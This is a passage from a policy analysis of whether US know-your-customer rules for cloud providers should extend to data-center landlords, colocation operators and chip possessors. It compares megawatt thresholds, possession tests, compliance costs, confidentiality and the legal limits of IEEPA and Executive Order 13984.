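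| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colocation | None | Operator | Probably the operator | Operator | Tenant |
| Wholesale lease or build-to-suit | None | None | Possibly the landlord | Landlord | Tenant |
| Powered shell | None | None | Probably none | Landlord | Tenant |
| Leased chips that the user keeps | Probably the lessor | Probably the lessor | Lessor | Landlord, if any | User |
| Contractor runs the customer's chips | Probably none | Probably none, unless it also provides colocation | Contractor | Landlord, if any | Customer |
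| Foreign cloud company in a leased American hall | Uncertain | Operator, if the data center is shared | Cloud company | Landlord | Cloud company |
| Subsidiary supplies its parent without a contract | Probably none | Probably none, unless the chips are in colocation | Probably the subsidiary | Landlord, if any | Subsidiary |
| Developer trains on its own campus | None | None | None | None | Developer |

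Naming colocation in the definition is the simplest change and the least useful. It would cover cages but not the whole halls and campuses where a tenant is more likely to train a large model, so a developer could avoid it by leasing an entire building. With no minimum size, a small foreign company with one cabinet of office servers would go through the same checks as a developer with ten thousand chips.

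If Commerce only added "colocation" to the list of managed, unmanaged and dedicated products, an operator could argue that it was still excluded, because colocation doesn't meet the definition's conditions. Commerce would have to make colocation a separate category. Even then, the duties on resellers would apply to colocation, so a foreign tenant that sublet a few cabinets might become a foreign reseller of IaaS.

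A definition that covered access to hardware would turn the preamble's loose sentence about third-party access into binding text and settle the hard cases about chip lessors and contractors. But "access" has no obvious limit. A colocation operator gives its customers physical access to their own machines, a carrier gives them network access, and an IT support firm gives office workers access to a server. The definition also might not cover the large leases that matter most, because the landlord provides a hall that contains no hardware when the lease begins.

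A megawatt threshold would cover those leases and exclude small customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly recommends first excluding computers that could not support a large training run, mainly to spare people who pose little risk. Choosing the number is difficult. The UK's 1-megawatt threshold would be far too low for this purpose, since it supports only about 500 chips, which would need more than six years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A 20-megawatt site has about 10,000 chips and would take just under four months.

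The threshold would have to fall as chips improve, because each megawatt will support more training. It should also apply to each tenant rather than to the whole building. Otherwise, an operator with 200 small customers in a 50-megawatt data center would have to identify all of them. Commerce would need to combine leases held by affiliated companies or covering linked buildings, or a developer could avoid the threshold by leasing four halls of 15 megawatts each.

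Possession is the only trigger that covers all eight arrangements, including a developer's own campus. It also puts the duty on the company that has the relevant information. A tenant knows its internet addresses, chips and training schedule, so it would not need to infer anything from metered electricity use.

The September 2024 threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would be too high for this purpose, though. About 44,000 B200 chips reach it at their theoretical peak for the precision commonly used in training. A developer with slightly fewer chips could perform 10²⁶ useful operations in about 26 days and finish the five-times-larger run described earlier in about 131 days instead of 100. A threshold of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ would correspond to about 11,000 chips, close to the 20-megawatt test.

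The main weakness of a possession test is that it relies on developers to report themselves. A developer trying to avoid attention might not, and Commerce would have no other source. Reports from landlords would provide one. If a data-center operator reported leasing 40 megawatts to a foreign company that had reported no cluster, Commerce would know to ask the company about it. Tax authorities similarly compare what banks report paying customers with what the customers report earning.

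The best design is therefore probably a combination of the last two versions, in which the operator files a short identity report and whoever possesses the chips files a fuller one. This would not require calling a landlord an IaaS provider or making the operator monitor workloads. The September proposal already provides a model for the fuller report.

### Breadth, cost and confidentiality

Data-center operators could fairly object that most of their customers have nothing to do with frontier AI. The UK government estimates that 28 percent of British businesses, and 62 percent of large ones, rely on data-center services. An American rule that included colocation without a threshold would probably affect many ordinary companies too. The objection is strong against such a rule but weak against one with a 20-megawatt threshold, which few customers other than cloud companies and AI developers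 would reach.

Even a high threshold would produce many reports about American cloud companies, whose identities are not in doubt. Commerce could exempt tenants that are US IaaS providers with identification programs. The proposal already avoids similar duplication by letting American resellers rely on the program of the provider whose service they resell.

Cost depends largely on the number of customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that each annual update of a provider's program would take half a week to two weeks of a manager's time and two or three days of a lawyer's time, and it adds time for checking each new account. A wholesale landlord might sign only a few leases a year and has already investigated each tenant, so its extra cost would be small compared with the rent. A retail colocation company with thousands of small customers would spend much more, and the information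 it collected would be less valuable.

Fast power meters would change this comparison because operators would have to buy them, protect them from tampering and investigate alarms. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high when a mistake leads to a report to a regulator. Requiring the method would be premature until someone has tested it at real sites.

Confidentiality is a better objection than cost. Developers often keep their sites secret, and the joint venture at Abilene did not name its tenant. A list of who leases how much power, and where, would help competitors and possibly attackers. Power readings taken several times a second would be even more sensitive, because they might show when a developer is training and how efficiently.

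But an identity report does not have to become public. The proposed rule already requires providers to secure customers' records and limit access to people who need them, and Commerce could accept the same duty for the reports it receives. Commercial contracts also commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals, so they usually restrict data about companies less. The UK bill exempts services that handle secret government data. Reports could still leak, which is a reason to collect only the tenant's identity, location and power capacity from operators.

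Heavier duties could also drive foreign developers to sites abroad, as critics of the original proposal warned. That risk seems smaller for a one-time identity check than for reports on training, because landlords and their lenders already ask similar questions.

### The emergency powers statute

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the main statute behind the proposed rule. After declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, the President can use it to regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He can also require people to keep and hand over records of these transactions.

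A lease to a foreign developer fits this language well because a lease is an interest in property, and the statute does not distinguish between renting a server and renting the hall that houses it. If the tenant is an American subsidiary, the government could argue that its foreign parent has an indirect interest. The proposed rule's exclusion of landlords therefore probably does not come from the statute.

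IEEPA does limit a wider definition in three ways. The first is that it requires a foreign interest. Commerce could ask all tenants for basic details to find out which are foreign, as the proposed rule does for cloud customers, but it could not use IEEPA to make a wholly American developer report its own cluster. Heim and colleagues favor extending providers' records to domestic customers above a frontier threshold. That would need another statute, which is presumably why the September proposal relied on the Defense Production Act.

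IEEPA also allows the President to deal only with the threat for which he declared an emergency, which here is malicious cyber activity from abroad. A duty limited to sites that could train a model useful for cyberattacks has a clear enough connection to that threat. The connection is weaker for a duty to identify every foreign tenant with a cabinet of servers, although hackers do use rented servers. A rule meant mainly to track foreign competition in AI would be hard to defend on this basis.

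IEEPA also bars the President from regulating, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information and informational materials. Trade associations raised a related complaint about the proposal's treatment of content delivery. Landlords would have more trouble making that argument, because a duty to identify a building's tenant does not regulate what the tenant sends or receives. The "access to hardware" version might create a duty on carriers, which would be easier to challenge on this ground.

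### How far Commerce could go alone

Order 13984 is a tighter limit than the statute because it covers only IaaS providers and includes its own definition of IaaS. Commerce seems to have understood this, since its proposal "adopts" the order's definition of an IaaS product but "clarifies" who counts as a provider and defines terms that the order leaves open, such as "customer" and "beneficial owner".

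Commerce could interpret unclear phrases in the definition, for example by issuing guidance that a chip lessor provides processing, or that a contractor running a customer's cluster does not. Courts have sometimes deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an executive order it administers, as the Supreme Court did in *Udall v. Tallman* (1965). But the only phrase in the order that might cover data-center landlords is "other fundamental computing resources", which does not naturally include floor space and electricity.

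The four versions depart from Order 13984 to different degrees. Naming colocation would do more than clarify the order, because it would add a product that fails the order's conditions. The "access to hardware" version would remove those conditions altogether. A megawatt threshold and a possession test do not define IaaS, so Commerce could not adopt either as an interpretation of the order. If Commerce tried any of the four without new authority, an affected operator would have a strong case in court.

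Commerce would also face a procedural obstacle if it covered landlords. Order 13984 told Commerce to give the public notice and a chance to comment, and courts generally require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that affected companies could have seen it coming. Commerce did ask which categories of products fall within its definition, which slightly strengthens the argument that landlords had notice. But a landlord reading the 2024 proposal had little reason to expect that the rule would apply to it. Commerce would be safer publishing a new proposal than adding landlords to a final version of the old one.

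The President could remove the main obstacle by amending Order 13984 or issuing a new order that covers large leases to foreign tenants. Neither step would need Congress, but a later President could revoke it, as happened with Order 14110. A statute would last longer and could include American developers. For example, Congress could add an identification requirement to the Remote Access Security Act, whose current text would expand export licensing but not cover landlords' records.
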